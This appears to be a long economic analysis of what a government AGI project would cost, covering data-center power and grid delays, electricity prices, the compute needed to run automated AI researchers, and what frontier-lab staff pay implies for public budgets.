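The low figure for buildings comes from Epoch AI's estimate of $14 billion per gigawatt of server power. The high one comes from Bernstein's estimate, reported by Wallstreetcn in June 2026, of $47.3 billion per gigawatt for a data center full of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks. That total includes $32.3 billion for 3,557 racks and $15 billion for land, the building, cooling and electrical equipment. By October, Bernstein had lowered its estimate of the price of a rack, and its totals ranged from $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion depending on the chips, according to 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026). If the number of racks is the same, the new total for Vera Rubin leaves about $13 billion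 for everything else.

Berg and Ho's 2025 figure of $8 billion for 7.4 GW of gas plants works out to $1.1 billion per gigawatt. *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026) describes buyers reserving factory slots years ahead. Turbines are only part of a power plant, but if the other costs had also risen 50%, a gigawatt would cost about $1.6 billion.

The grid figure comes from a single project. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) reports that SpaceX cites $3.6 billion in grid upgrades for an Arizona site with a requested capacity of up to 6 GW. The cost depends heavily on what lines and substations are already nearby, so upgrades for another site could easily cost several times as much or almost nothing.

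The low figure uses the reference budget's electricity price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the high figure uses 8.34 cents. The higher price is Epoch AI's average of 2024 state industrial prices, which gives more weight to states with more data center projects.

### The power behind the published estimates

Stargate Abilene uses 809 watts of server power per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's cost model adds 14% for cooling and other overheads, which brings the figure to about 920 watts. The last column of the table applies that rate to each estimate.

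| | H100-equivalents | Stated power | Watts per H100-equivalent | Power at Abilene's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2030 | 100 million | 100 GW | 1,000 | 92 GW |
| Berg and Ho, end of 2027 | 27 million | 7.4 GW | 274 | 25 GW |
| Leicht | 7.5 million | 5-6 GW | 670-800 | 6.9 GW |
| CERN for AI | 1 million | 0.47 GW | 470 | 0.9 GW |
| Reference budget | 3 million | 2.25 GW | 750 | 2.8 GW |

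Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so the last column is too high for a cluster that opens in 2028 or 2030. Its figures are reasonable for a cluster built with 2026's chips.

CERN for AI's power estimate of 470 MW, which covers only the servers, was too low, but its building price of €14 million per megawatt of server power was much more accurate. That price is equivalent to about $12 billion per gigawatt of whole-site power, which is within the current range.

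Leicht's $10 billion for grid improvements and generation would pay for about 5.9 GW of both at Berg and Ho's price for gas plants and SpaceX's for grid upgrades. That is enough to supply the whole project, though Leicht expected to build only some of the capacity.

A cluster of 2026 chips needs 2.8 GW of capacity, more than the 2.25 GW in the reference budget. The budget's electricity bill is still about right, because servers rarely draw all the power they could. Epoch AI puts average use at 71% of capacity, or about 2 GW for this cluster. But the buildings and transformers have to handle the full 2.8 GW, which would cost $30 billion to $42 billion at the prices above. The $30 billion in the reference budget is at the bottom of that range.

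### Why Berg and Ho's 7.4 GW is too low

Berg and Ho's power figure is the one furthest from what real sites use. In a footnote, they started from 1.275 kilowatts per H100, plus 10% for overheads. Without any gains in efficiency, the project would need

27 million × 1.275 kW × 1.1 ≈ 38 GW

They then applied their 40% annual gain in efficiency, assuming each chip matches the trend for the year it ships. If the chips arrive in three yearly batches that grow as in the calculation based on Apollo's budget, and the batches benefit from one, two and three years of improvement, the total falls by half, to about 19 GW.

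The footnote also includes a utilization of 0.4. Multiplying 19 GW by 0.4 gives 7.6 GW, close to the published 7.4 GW. Better hardware can't explain the drop from 38 GW to 7.4 GW. That would take a fivefold gain in efficiency, or nearly five years of improvement at 40% a year, and the project was supposed to finish in two and a half years.

Berg and Ho almost certainly scaled the power by the share of peak arithmetic speed that a training run achieves. This is a mistake because a chip running at 40% of its peak speed still draws a lot of power while it moves data or waits for it. At 71% of full power, the figure in Epoch AI's later cost model, the average draw would be about 13 GW, but the site would still need equipment for the full 18.5 GW.

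The correction hardly changes the total cost. At Berg and Ho's price, 18.5 GW of gas plants costs $20 billion instead of $8 billion, and the $20 billion is less than 3% of their $732 billion budget.

The difference between the power estimates matters more for whether the project could get enough electricity. Berg and Ho argued that developers already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas capacity in 2027, enough for the whole cluster. That is less than half of the higher estimate of 18.5 GW, which is more than three times New York City's average consumption. Spreading the chips over dozens of sites would make the power easier to find, but Berg and Ho's conclusion that power would not hold back a centralized project depends on the lower estimate.

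### How much power $1 trillion can buy

Aschenbrenner's cluster for 2030 has the opposite problem, because its total cost per gigawatt would not cover even the buildings and cooling at today's prices. In the *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he cited an estimate of about 1,400 watts for an H100 and its share of the data center, and rounded this down to 1,000 watts per H100-equivalent. He kept that figure for every year to 2030, but his cost per H100-equivalent falls from about $50,000 to about $10,000. The cost per gigawatt therefore falls from about $50 billion for GPT-4's cluster to about $10 billion for the 2030 cluster.

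Clusters of 100,000 H100s cost roughly $4 billion each and used about 150 MW. At that price, $1 trillion buys 37 GW. It buys 25 to 29 GW at Bernstein's October price range, and 17 to 20 GW at Nvidia's own figure, which *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) gives as $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt.

Aschenbrenner's number of chips could still be right. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that computing performance per watt improved by 34% a year. If that continued from 2024 to 2030, the power needed per H100-equivalent would fall from 1,400 watts to about 240, and 100 million H100-equivalents would need 24 GW. So the trillion-dollar cluster would more likely need 20 to 40 GW than 100 GW. At 37 GW, it would use under 8% of the electricity the United States produces, rather than the 20% or more he predicted.

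He estimated that 100 GW of gas plants would cost about $100 billion, at just under $1,000 per kilowatt. At the prices above, gas plants for a cluster of 24 to 37 GW would cost $26 billion to $59 billion. He was right that gas plants are affordable compared with the chips, but he expected that companies could build efficient ones in about two years, which now looks optimistic.

### Waiting for power

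Martucci (2026) reports in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* that GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, was already taking reservations in July for delivery in 2031. A four-year project that began in January 2027 would end before those turbines arrived. Smaller turbines and engines are available sooner. Large transformers in North America take more than two years to arrive on average, and sometimes five, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026).

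A large American data center takes an estimated 30 months to start operating if it waits for a grid connection, and 18 months if it generates its own power on site. On-site power costs more and is difficult to provide at the scale of gigawatts, so most operators use it only until the grid connection is ready. The estimated average across both routes is 24 months in the United States and 42 in Germany, a disadvantage for a European project.

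The cost of waiting depends on what is already on site. Epoch AI's cost model charges a data center's owner 24% of the price of its servers and network each year, to cover both their loss of value and the cost of the money tied up in them. For the reference budget's chips, six months without power therefore costs

$60 billion × 0.24 × 0.5 = $7.2 billion

That is more than four years of electricity costs. If the buildings are also finished and empty, the model's 13% annual charge on them adds about $2 billion.

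The $7.2 billion is the value of six months of useful life lost on chips the government has already bought, not an extra payment. To avoid that loss, it would be worth paying up to $3.2 billion more per gigawatt, two to three times the cost of a gas plant, for a power source that was ready six months earlier, or an extra 9 cents per kilowatt-hour for all four years.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a commercial site. They modeled a 100 MW data center worth about $10 billion over its life. A one-year delay costs $550 million, compared with $441 million for doubling the price of electricity and $168 million for doubling the cost of turbines. Most of the loss from delay is revenue that arrives late, which matters less to a state project without customers, but a government racing a rival has other reasons to avoid delay.

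A government can reduce the loss by ordering chips later. Developers usually install chips last, so little money sits idle if a delay becomes clear early enough. This works only if the supplier is flexible about delivery dates. During a shortage, a buyer that gives up its place in the queue may wait a long time for another. It might do better to take the chips and resell them.

Berg and Ho suggested using the Defense Production Act to move the project's turbine orders to the front of the queue. Other buyers would then wait longer, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that this kind of central control could fail to work as intended. They prefer measures that free up existing supply, and cite an International Energy Agency estimate that the United States and the EU could accommodate 110 GW of new data centers if those sites cut their use of the grid 1% of the time.

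A state project can accept that condition more easily than a cloud company, because a training run can save its progress and pause, while a cloud company can't easily switch off its customers on the hottest afternoon of the year. Pausing for one percent of four years, or about 15 days, would waste roughly $600 million of the chips' $60 billion cost. If agreeing to those pauses brought the grid connection forward by six months, it would save 12 times as much.

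### The reference budget at other power prices

The next table varies the price of electricity and adds the cost of gas plants large enough to supply all 2.25 GW. The rest of the budget is $102 billion in every row.

| Case | Electricity | New gas plants | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference budget, 7 cents per kilowatt-hour | $5.5 billion | none | $107.5 billion |
| Electricity at 4 cents | $3.2 billion | none | $105.2 billion |
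| Electricity at 12 cents | $9.5 billion | none | $111.5 billion |
| Own gas plants at the 2025 price | $5.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $110.0 billion |
| Own gas plants at twice that price | $5.5 billion | $5.0 billion | $112.5 billion |
| Plants at twice the price, electricity at 12 cents | $9.5 billion | $5.0 billion | $116.5 billion |

Tripling the price of electricity, from 4 cents to 12, raises the total by only 6%. Even the most expensive case adds $9 billion to the reference budget, less than a third of what a 50% rise in chip prices would add. The rows with gas plants include some costs twice, because the price of electricity normally covers part of the cost of building the power plant. A project that owned its plants would pay mainly for fuel and maintenance.

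Electricity prices can still affect where companies build. The European technology policy think tank interface notes that OpenAI paused a data center project in the UK in April 2026, citing high electricity costs and regulatory uncertainty. A company that can build in several countries has good reason to avoid an expensive one, even if the savings are a small part of its costs. A government that wants the cluster in its own country has less choice, and at these prices it can afford to pay more for electricity if that gets the chips running sooner.

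## What it costs to run automated AI researchers

A state project would probably use many copies of its finished model as automated AI researchers. It would need compute both to run the copies and to test the ideas they generate.

Most published budgets leave out the cost of running automated AI researchers because they size the cluster for a training run. Berg and Ho converted three years of spending into a single 100-day run, and the CERN for AI budget has no line for inference. Leicht came closest to including the cost by naming the project's own coding agents as one reason it would need far more compute than a pretraining run, but he did not say how many of the 3 million chips the agents would use.

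### A million researchers on 6% of a company's chips

AI 2027's compute forecast, from April 2025, has the most detailed calculation. It projects that at the end of 2027 the leading AI company could run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent model at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its compute.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| World's AI chips, end of 2027 | 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025, growing 2.25-fold a year | 100 million |
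| Leading company's average in the last quarter | about 15% of the world's total | 15 million |
| Running AI researchers | 6% of the company's compute | about 1 million |
| Specialized inference chips | 100 H100-equivalents each | 10,000 chips |
| Copies | 2 trillion parameters (weights), 430 tokens a second | 600,000 |

A token is a word or part of a word. The last row is from the forecast's detailed table, which doesn't match its summary. A million copies at 500 words a second would produce about twice as much text as 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second.

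The whole company would draw about 10 GW, of which the AI researchers would use roughly 0.6 GW. AI 2027 keeps their share of compute at 6% throughout 2027 because running more of them would leave too little compute for experiments.

The price of the specialized chip is the least certain part of the estimate. AI 2027 assumes that the company designs the chip in-house and pays about $600,000 for each one, or $6 billion for 10,000. Each chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory, which alone would cost about $940,000 at Bernstein's 2027 forecast of $53 per gigabyte. A state project would probably have to use ordinary chips, which cost $30 billion for 1 million H100-equivalents at the reference budget's all-in price.

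### What changes the number of copies

To write one token, a chip has to read the model's weights and the copy's working memory, which holds the text the copy is dealing with. Many copies can share one reading of the weights, but each has its own working memory. AI 2027 put that at about 25 gigabytes for 20,000 tokens of text. At 430 tokens a second, each copy therefore needs the chip to read 10.75 TB a second. If ten chips share each set of weights, reading those takes another 43 TB a second per chip. The specialized chip can read 720 TB a second, so it can run

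(720 − 43) ÷ 10.75 ≈ 63 copies

and 10,000 chips can run about 630,000, close to the forecast's figure. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Copies on 1 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| None | 630,000 |
| A tenth of the speed | 6.4 million |
| 10 trillion parameters instead of 2 trillion | 190,000 |
| Ordinary chips, with half the memory speed | 300,000 |
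| 100,000 tokens of text per copy instead of 20,000 | 130,000 |
| Larger model, ordinary chips and longer text together | 27,000 |

Arithmetic speed limits the larger model more than memory does. Its row assumes the chips reach 40% of their peak speed on 4-bit numbers. The calculation also uses 25 gigabytes of working memory for both model sizes, although AI 2027 calculated that figure for the larger one. A smaller model would probably need less, so the forecast's 1 million copies may be possible.

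Running AI researchers at very high speeds is expensive. In AI 2027's example, 1,000 specialized chips can run 440,000 copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Each of the faster copies runs 30 times as fast, but the chips produce only about a fifteenth as many tokens in total. That speed is worth paying for only when the rest of the project can't proceed until one long chain of reasoning is finished.

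### What automated research cost in 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that halves the effective key size of HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate US standard. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at the API prices that outside developers pay to use the model.

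At $100,000 per 60 hours, one effort running continuously would cost about $14.6 million a year. Running 10,000 in parallel would cost about $146 billion a year, more than the four-year reference budget.

But that pays for 10,000 teams, because several agents worked on HAWK together. A rough price for one agent can be calculated from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organization was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and the 90th percentile user more than $7,000. The average was therefore at least $940 per person per day, even if the lower half used nothing. The organization was getting 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday, so each agent workday cost at least about $300. An agent running around the clock would cost at least about $330,000 a year, and 10,000 of them would cost at least about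 $3.3 billion.

Leicht set aside $3 billion for American coding agents during his project's first 18 months. Spread over 3,000 staff, that is about $670,000 per person per year, nearly three times the minimum average at OpenAI. The amount looks sufficient for 2026, though OpenAI's usage is growing rapidly. It is less certain that the labs would sell to the project. Leicht noted that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones. After 18 months, he expected the project to rely mainly on its own agents, whose cost would not be listed separately from the chip budget.

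### Why an owner pays less

An API price has to cover idle chips, staff, the research behind the model and any profit. A state project pays for its staff and research elsewhere in its budget, so using API prices for its own agents would count those costs twice.

The reference cluster costs about $8,000 a year per H100-equivalent, including buildings and electricity. If the project had to spend $146 billion a year at that rate, it would be running 18 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as the world had at the end of 2025.

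A second result from Anthropic allows a better estimate. Mythos Preview also improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. This took a billion output tokens and again cost about $100,000. If the HAWK work produced as many tokens in its 60 hours, 10,000 teams would produce 46 million tokens a second. Under AI 2027's assumptions, that would take about 180,000 H100-equivalents and cost the chips' owner $1.4 billion a year. With the larger model, ordinary chips and longer text, it would take about 4 million H100-equivalents and cost $32 billion a year.

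The range is wide because Anthropic has not published the model's size. Even the high end is less than a quarter of the API price, but that case would require more chips than the reference cluster has.

Better software can also lower costs. In *TasteVal*, a test of AI research ability, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) made a small change that let the model acting as researcher reuse text it had already processed. This cut the model's API cost about fivefold, with no measured loss of performance.

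### How much research AI already does

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, so humans still led most of the work. *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок* (Сизов, 2026) also reports that Claude collaborated with staff on about 90% of their work and that more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the same time. Running that many agents around the clock would cost about $10 billion a year at API prices, based on OpenAI's minimum cost per agent.

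OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern still needs supervision. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

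Researchers disagree about how much faster this makes research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR researcher Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, he concluded that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with him.

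Both can be right, because research needs compute as well as labor. A researcher who produces twice as many ideas but has the same number of chips to test them on won't make progress twice as fast.

### The competition for experiments

An AI researcher that chooses better experiments can partly offset the chips needed to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn measured this with eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The AI being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100. Every AI tested used the same coding agent, and 24 human experts worked with that agent under the same limits.

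The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less computing time than the best expert attempt at each task to reach the same result (95% confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

This evidence doesn't justify cutting a government's experiment budget by a factor of 2.3. Jaffe and Sherburn measured time on a single chip, and halving that time doesn't necessarily halve the number of chips needed. Their tasks also had fast, reliable scoring. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. None of the 540 submissions they classified contained a genuinely new component, so the models were mostly tuning and combining known methods.

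Extra thinking can substitute for some experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments instead of waiting, and its efficiency rose by 38% while the total cost rose by 53%. The confidence interval for the efficiency gain includes zero. Even if the gain is real, the extra thinking is worth its cost only when chips for experiments are expensive compared with inference, which is more likely in large experiments. An Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282, of which at most $100 was for the H100. If the same amount of thinking guided an experiment on 1,000 chips, inference would be a tiny part of the cost.

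### Saving on pay or buying more compute

In the same tests, an expert's attempt cost $9,123, mostly for pay, or about 32 times as much as an AI attempt. But the reference budget includes only $12 billion for staff over four years, so replacing all of them would save less than half of the roughly $29 billion it would cost to add 900,000 H100-equivalents for AI researchers.

A project using automated AI researchers would still need people to check their work. Mythos Preview took a week to find an attack on AES, and two researchers then spent nearly a month making sure it was correct. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a similar problem at Anthropic, where human code review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of the code.

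Automation also seems to increase the demand for experiments. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, though the company also had much more compute than in 2025. When new security rules that month cut the chips used for reinforcement learning on its Astra models by 59%, work on other models used about 85% of the freed capacity. A project that automates its research would therefore probably need to buy more compute, even if it hired fewer people.

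### Reserving part of the reference cluster

In the table, the project sets aside part of the reference cluster for AI researchers during the final training run. The low end of the range for the number of copies is for the larger model with longer text, and the high end is for the smaller model with shorter text, both on ordinary chips. The last column gives the four-year total if the project instead buys more chips for the researchers and keeps all 3 million for training.

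| Share reserved | AI researchers | Largest 100-day run | Days to match the full cluster's run | Total with extra chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 1.04 × 10^28 FLOP | 100 | $107 billion |
| 10% | 8,000-90,000 | 9.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 111 | $117 billion |
| 30% | 24,000-270,000 | 7.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 143 | $136 billion |
| 60% | 49,000-530,000 | 4.1 × 10^27 FLOP | 250 | $165 billion |

If methods improve sixfold a year, a 10% reserve sets the project back by the equivalent of about three weeks of algorithmic progress, a 30% reserve by ten weeks, and a 60% reserve by six months. AI researchers who made methods improve 25% faster for two years before the final run would gain six months, enough to make up for the 60% reserve.

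They could do that only with enough compute for experiments. Research at OpenAI's 2024 ratio would take about 70% of the cluster's time over four years, so a permanent 30% reserve would use up the rest. With 60% reserved, the project would have to get the same research results with a little over half the compute. Opus 5.5's measured efficiency would be enough for that, but half that efficiency, as in the tests with hidden scoring, would not.

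A 10% reserve is a safer starting point, and the project can increase it if its AI researchers prove useful. It could also pause them during the final training run and use every chip for that run, but research would then stop for more than three months while rivals continued theirs.

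## What staff would cost at frontier-lab pay

A state project will need people to direct its AI systems and check their research, however many systems it runs. Two of the published budgets assume about 3,000 staff, but their annual staff costs differ almost tenfold. The CERN for AI budget allows €1.5 billion a year ($1.7 billion at $1.14 to the euro), and Leicht's allows more than $16 billion. The reference budget's $3 billion is much closer to the lower figure.

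### Two budgets for 3,000 people

Juijn and colleagues used one average, €500,000 a year (about $570,000), for everybody from the chief scientist to the newest engineer.

Leicht divided his staff into tiers. The last column of the table shows what his totals imply.

| | People | Four-year cost | Implied cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 7 | $2.5 billion | $89 million a year |
| Senior researchers | 150 | $10 billion | $17 million a year |
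| Technical staff | 3,000 | $40 billion | $3.3 million a year |
| Buyouts of stock that recruits give up | about 3,160 | $10 billion | $3.2 million, once |
| Total | | $62.5 billion | |

Leicht rounded the total to $65 billion, but his $10 billion for senior researchers is more than double what his own pay figures imply. At the $5 million to $8 million a year he gave, 150 people would cost $3 billion to $4.8 billion over four years. Correcting this would lower the total to about $56 billion.

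The technical staff matter much more, since they account for nearly two-thirds of the bill. Leicht put their cost at almost six times the CERN for AI average because his project has no shares to offer and would have to pay in cash what American labs pay in stock.

### What the labs pay in cash and stock

Anthropic's filings for its share sale are the best public evidence of what frontier labs pay. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports an average cost of $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.28 million a year. *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026) reports that stock made up $1.1 billion of the quarter's $1.7 billion. That is about $830,000 a year in stock per employee and $450,000 in salary, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes.

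The CERN for AI average would therefore cover Anthropic's cash costs, with little left to replace the stock awards. The reference budget's $1 million is somewhat below the full cost. Both comparisons probably make the state budgets look more generous than they are, because Anthropic's average includes sales and support staff, who usually earn less than researchers. The average is also lowered by using the headcount at the end of the quarter, since the company is growing fast. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) puts the workforce at roughly 940 at the end of 2024.

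OpenAI's UK accounts give a higher figure. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports total staff costs of £258 million, including share awards, for an average of 110 people. At about $1.32 to the pound, that is $3.1 million each, close to Leicht's $3.3 million. A few large awards could distort the average in an office that small.

Meta's offers in 2025 were far higher, but they went to few people. In June of that year, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such packages usually pay out over several years, so recruits may collect much less than the headline value. Kabir mentions a researcher who reportedly joined Meta for more than $1 billion and left after a year.

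### Stock that has risen in value

A company normally records a stock award at its value on the grant date and spreads that cost over the years the employee must stay to keep the shares. If the share price then rises, the employee has more to lose by leaving than the accounts show.

Anthropic's founders are the extreme case. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, earned $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year*). But the seven founders together hold about $200 billion (Gerut 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*), or nearly $29 billion each. They could keep any shares they have already earned if they left, but Leicht's $357 million per founder over four years would still hardly tempt someone that rich. His project would therefore need leaders who care about something other than money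 or who have not yet made a fortune.

The same problem affects ordinary engineers on a smaller scale. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025, and in November 2026 the company was aiming for $1.02 trillion, according to EconoTimes. Allowing for newly issued shares, that valuation would make each share worth roughly five times as much. An engineer who joined at the lower price with a four-year award worth $3.3 million, the Anthropic average, would still have three-quarters of it left to earn after a year. At the higher price, that part would be worth about $12 million, up from $2.5 million.

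Including four years of cash pay, staying is worth about $14 million to this engineer. Leicht's project would pay $16.5 million, including the buyout, which is about right for someone who joined before the shares rose. It is far too generous for someone hired at the current share price, who would earn about $5 million over four years at Anthropic's average. The reference budget would pay $4 million, which is too little for either.

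Leicht's buyout budget is low if the project pays buyouts on top of salaries. Replacing $12 million of stock each for half of the 3,000 technical staff would take about $19 billion, nearly twice what he set aside. But his $3.3 million salaries already compensate for much of the same loss. A project could save money by valuing each recruit's stock and offering one package, instead of paying everyone the high salary plus a buyout. It would also pay less if AI shares fell before it started hiring.

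At an average income tax rate of 40%, a European coalition would recover $16 billion of the $40 billion for technical staff. This would be new revenue if the recruits moved from California to Europe. A US project would bring in much less new revenue by hiring people who already pay tax in the United States.

### Staff as a share of development cost

Staff account for a larger share of costs in older research than in the reference budget, where they make up 11%. Cottier and colleagues studied four models released by the end of 2023: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. They estimated that research and development staff accounted for 29% to 49% of each model's development cost, or roughly a fifth to a third without equity.

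They estimated staff numbers from the contributors listed on each model's paper. For three of the models, they assumed that a typical contributor spent about 20% of a full-time workload on the project. Their median cost per full-time employee was $330,000 a year, about a quarter of Anthropic's average in 2026.

Pay has risen since then, but spending on compute has probably risen faster. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on staff and $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, so staff were 26% of the two combined. In the third quarter, compute spending reached $9.86 billion, according to Sacra, and the staff share fell to 15%. Much of that quarter's spending went on short-term capacity, so the staff share may partly recover.

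These shares are not directly comparable with the older ones, because they include staff who sell the product and compute that serves customers. Leaving out compute for customers raises the first-half staff share to about 34%, within the range for the four older models. That figure overstates the share for development staff, because it still includes salespeople's pay. If half of the pay went to research and development staff, their share would be about 21%.

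Staff pay is even more likely to be a small share of spending in a state project, since the reference budget buys about 1,000 H100-equivalents per staff member.

### What a government can pay

The US government could not pay these averages to ordinary civil servants. The main federal pay scale, the General Schedule, tops out at just under $200,000 in 2026. Agencies can get permission to pay up to about $250,000, a cabinet secretary's salary, for a limited number of critical posts. Paying more requires approval from the president, whose own salary is $400,000.

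Recent hiring programs have mostly worked within these limits. The US Tech Force, announced in December 2025, set out to hire about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms at salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. Its corporate partners agreed to consider them for jobs afterwards. In June 2025, the Army instead made four technology executives, including one each from Meta and OpenAI, part-time officers. They kept their company jobs, so the Army did not have to replace their stock compensation. This arrangement is useful for getting advice, but training a frontier model requires full-time staff.

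Conflict-of-interest rules also generally bar full-time federal employees from working on matters that affect companies whose shares they own. A recruit from a frontier lab might have to sell their shares in the lab before starting.

National laboratories have more freedom in setting pay, because contractors run 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 laboratories and their employees are outside the federal pay scale. The government reimburses each contractor employee's pay only up to a limit of somewhat under $700,000 a year, although agencies can make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers. A laboratory could therefore match Anthropic's average cash pay for most of its staff, but would need exceptions to match the company's stock compensation as well.

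A contract with an AI company would avoid most of these limits. If the government buys a finished service at a fixed price, the company decides what to pay its staff and can keep offering them shares. The contract price would then include staff costs and the company's profit, so a project with a small payroll in its budget might not be cheaper.

Leicht wanted his project structured like a private company, which would also free it from civil service pay scales. Ministers would still have to defend salaries several times their own, paid mostly with public money.

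### Whether mission and compute can replace pay

Juijn and colleagues argued that large clusters attract researchers, because many academics moved to companies to test their ideas at scale. The reference project would have an advantage here, with 1,000 H100-equivalents per person. Anthropic has perhaps 380 to 510 per person, judging by what its third-quarter spending could rent, and also has to use them to serve customers. The 333 per person planned for CERN for AI would no longer be unusually high. But the reference project has to recruit people before its data centers open.

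They also argued that respected leaders bring others with them. Their examples were Geoffrey Irving, who joined the UK's AI Safety Institute, and Paul Christiano, who joined its US counterpart. The UK institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, has built a technical staff of roughly a hundred while advertising research salaries of up to about £145,000. The top salary is a sixteenth of the average staff cost at OpenAI's UK arm, so some very good people will accept far less pay to do public work.

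This doesn't show that a state AGI project could hire 3,000 people on those terms. The institute tests other developers' models. This work appeals to people who worry about AI risk, some of whom might refuse to help build AGI faster. The institute also needs far fewer specialists in running enormous training clusters, who are among the hardest staff to find.

The Meta researcher's departure suggests that high pay isn't always enough either. Leicht thought recruits would need an interesting challenge, a mission they believed in, and enough money to make joining "attractive rather than suicidal". The evidence fits his view best. A strong mission might fill the leadership and the first hundred posts at a discount, but it would be very risky to budget for the same discount for everyone.

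### The reference budget at three pay levels

The table keeps the assumption of 3,000 staff for four years and varies only their average cost. It shows the results for the reference cluster and for clusters one-tenth and ten times its size.

| Cost per person per year | Staff | 300,000 H100-equivalents | 3 million | 30 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3 million | $3.6 billion | $13 billion | $99 billion | $959 billion |
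| $1 million | $12 billion | $22 billion | $107 billion | $967 billion |
| $3.3 million | $40 billion | $49 billion | $135 billion | $995 billion |

The small project's cost depends mostly on pay, and nearly quadruples from the first row to the last. The same change in pay adds 36% to the cost of the reference project and less than 4% to the cost of the largest. Pay therefore matters in the largest project only because it affects whom the project can hire.

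Lower pay can backfire even at the reference size. Paying each employee $0.3 million instead of $1 million saves $8.4 billion, but the project would lose about as much if its chips stood idle for seven months because it couldn't find people to use them.

Paying staff $3.3 million instead of $1 million costs another $28 billion, the price of about 920,000 H100-equivalents. The extra pay can be worth it if the recruits know the labs' latest methods. If methods improve sixfold a year, a project two months behind its rival needs about 35% more chips, buildings and electricity to match it, and the extra would cost $33 billion. If they improve 2.8-fold a year, a three-month lag costs about $28 billion. A project that needs only to reach a fixed capability, and can wait for methods to become public, has much less reason to pay so much.

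The project also doesn't have to pay everyone the top rate. In the reference budget, about $12 billion would cover 500 people at $3.3 million a year and 2,500 at the CERN for AI average of $570,000. The lower-paid staff might resent the gap, or leave for a lab that offered them shares.
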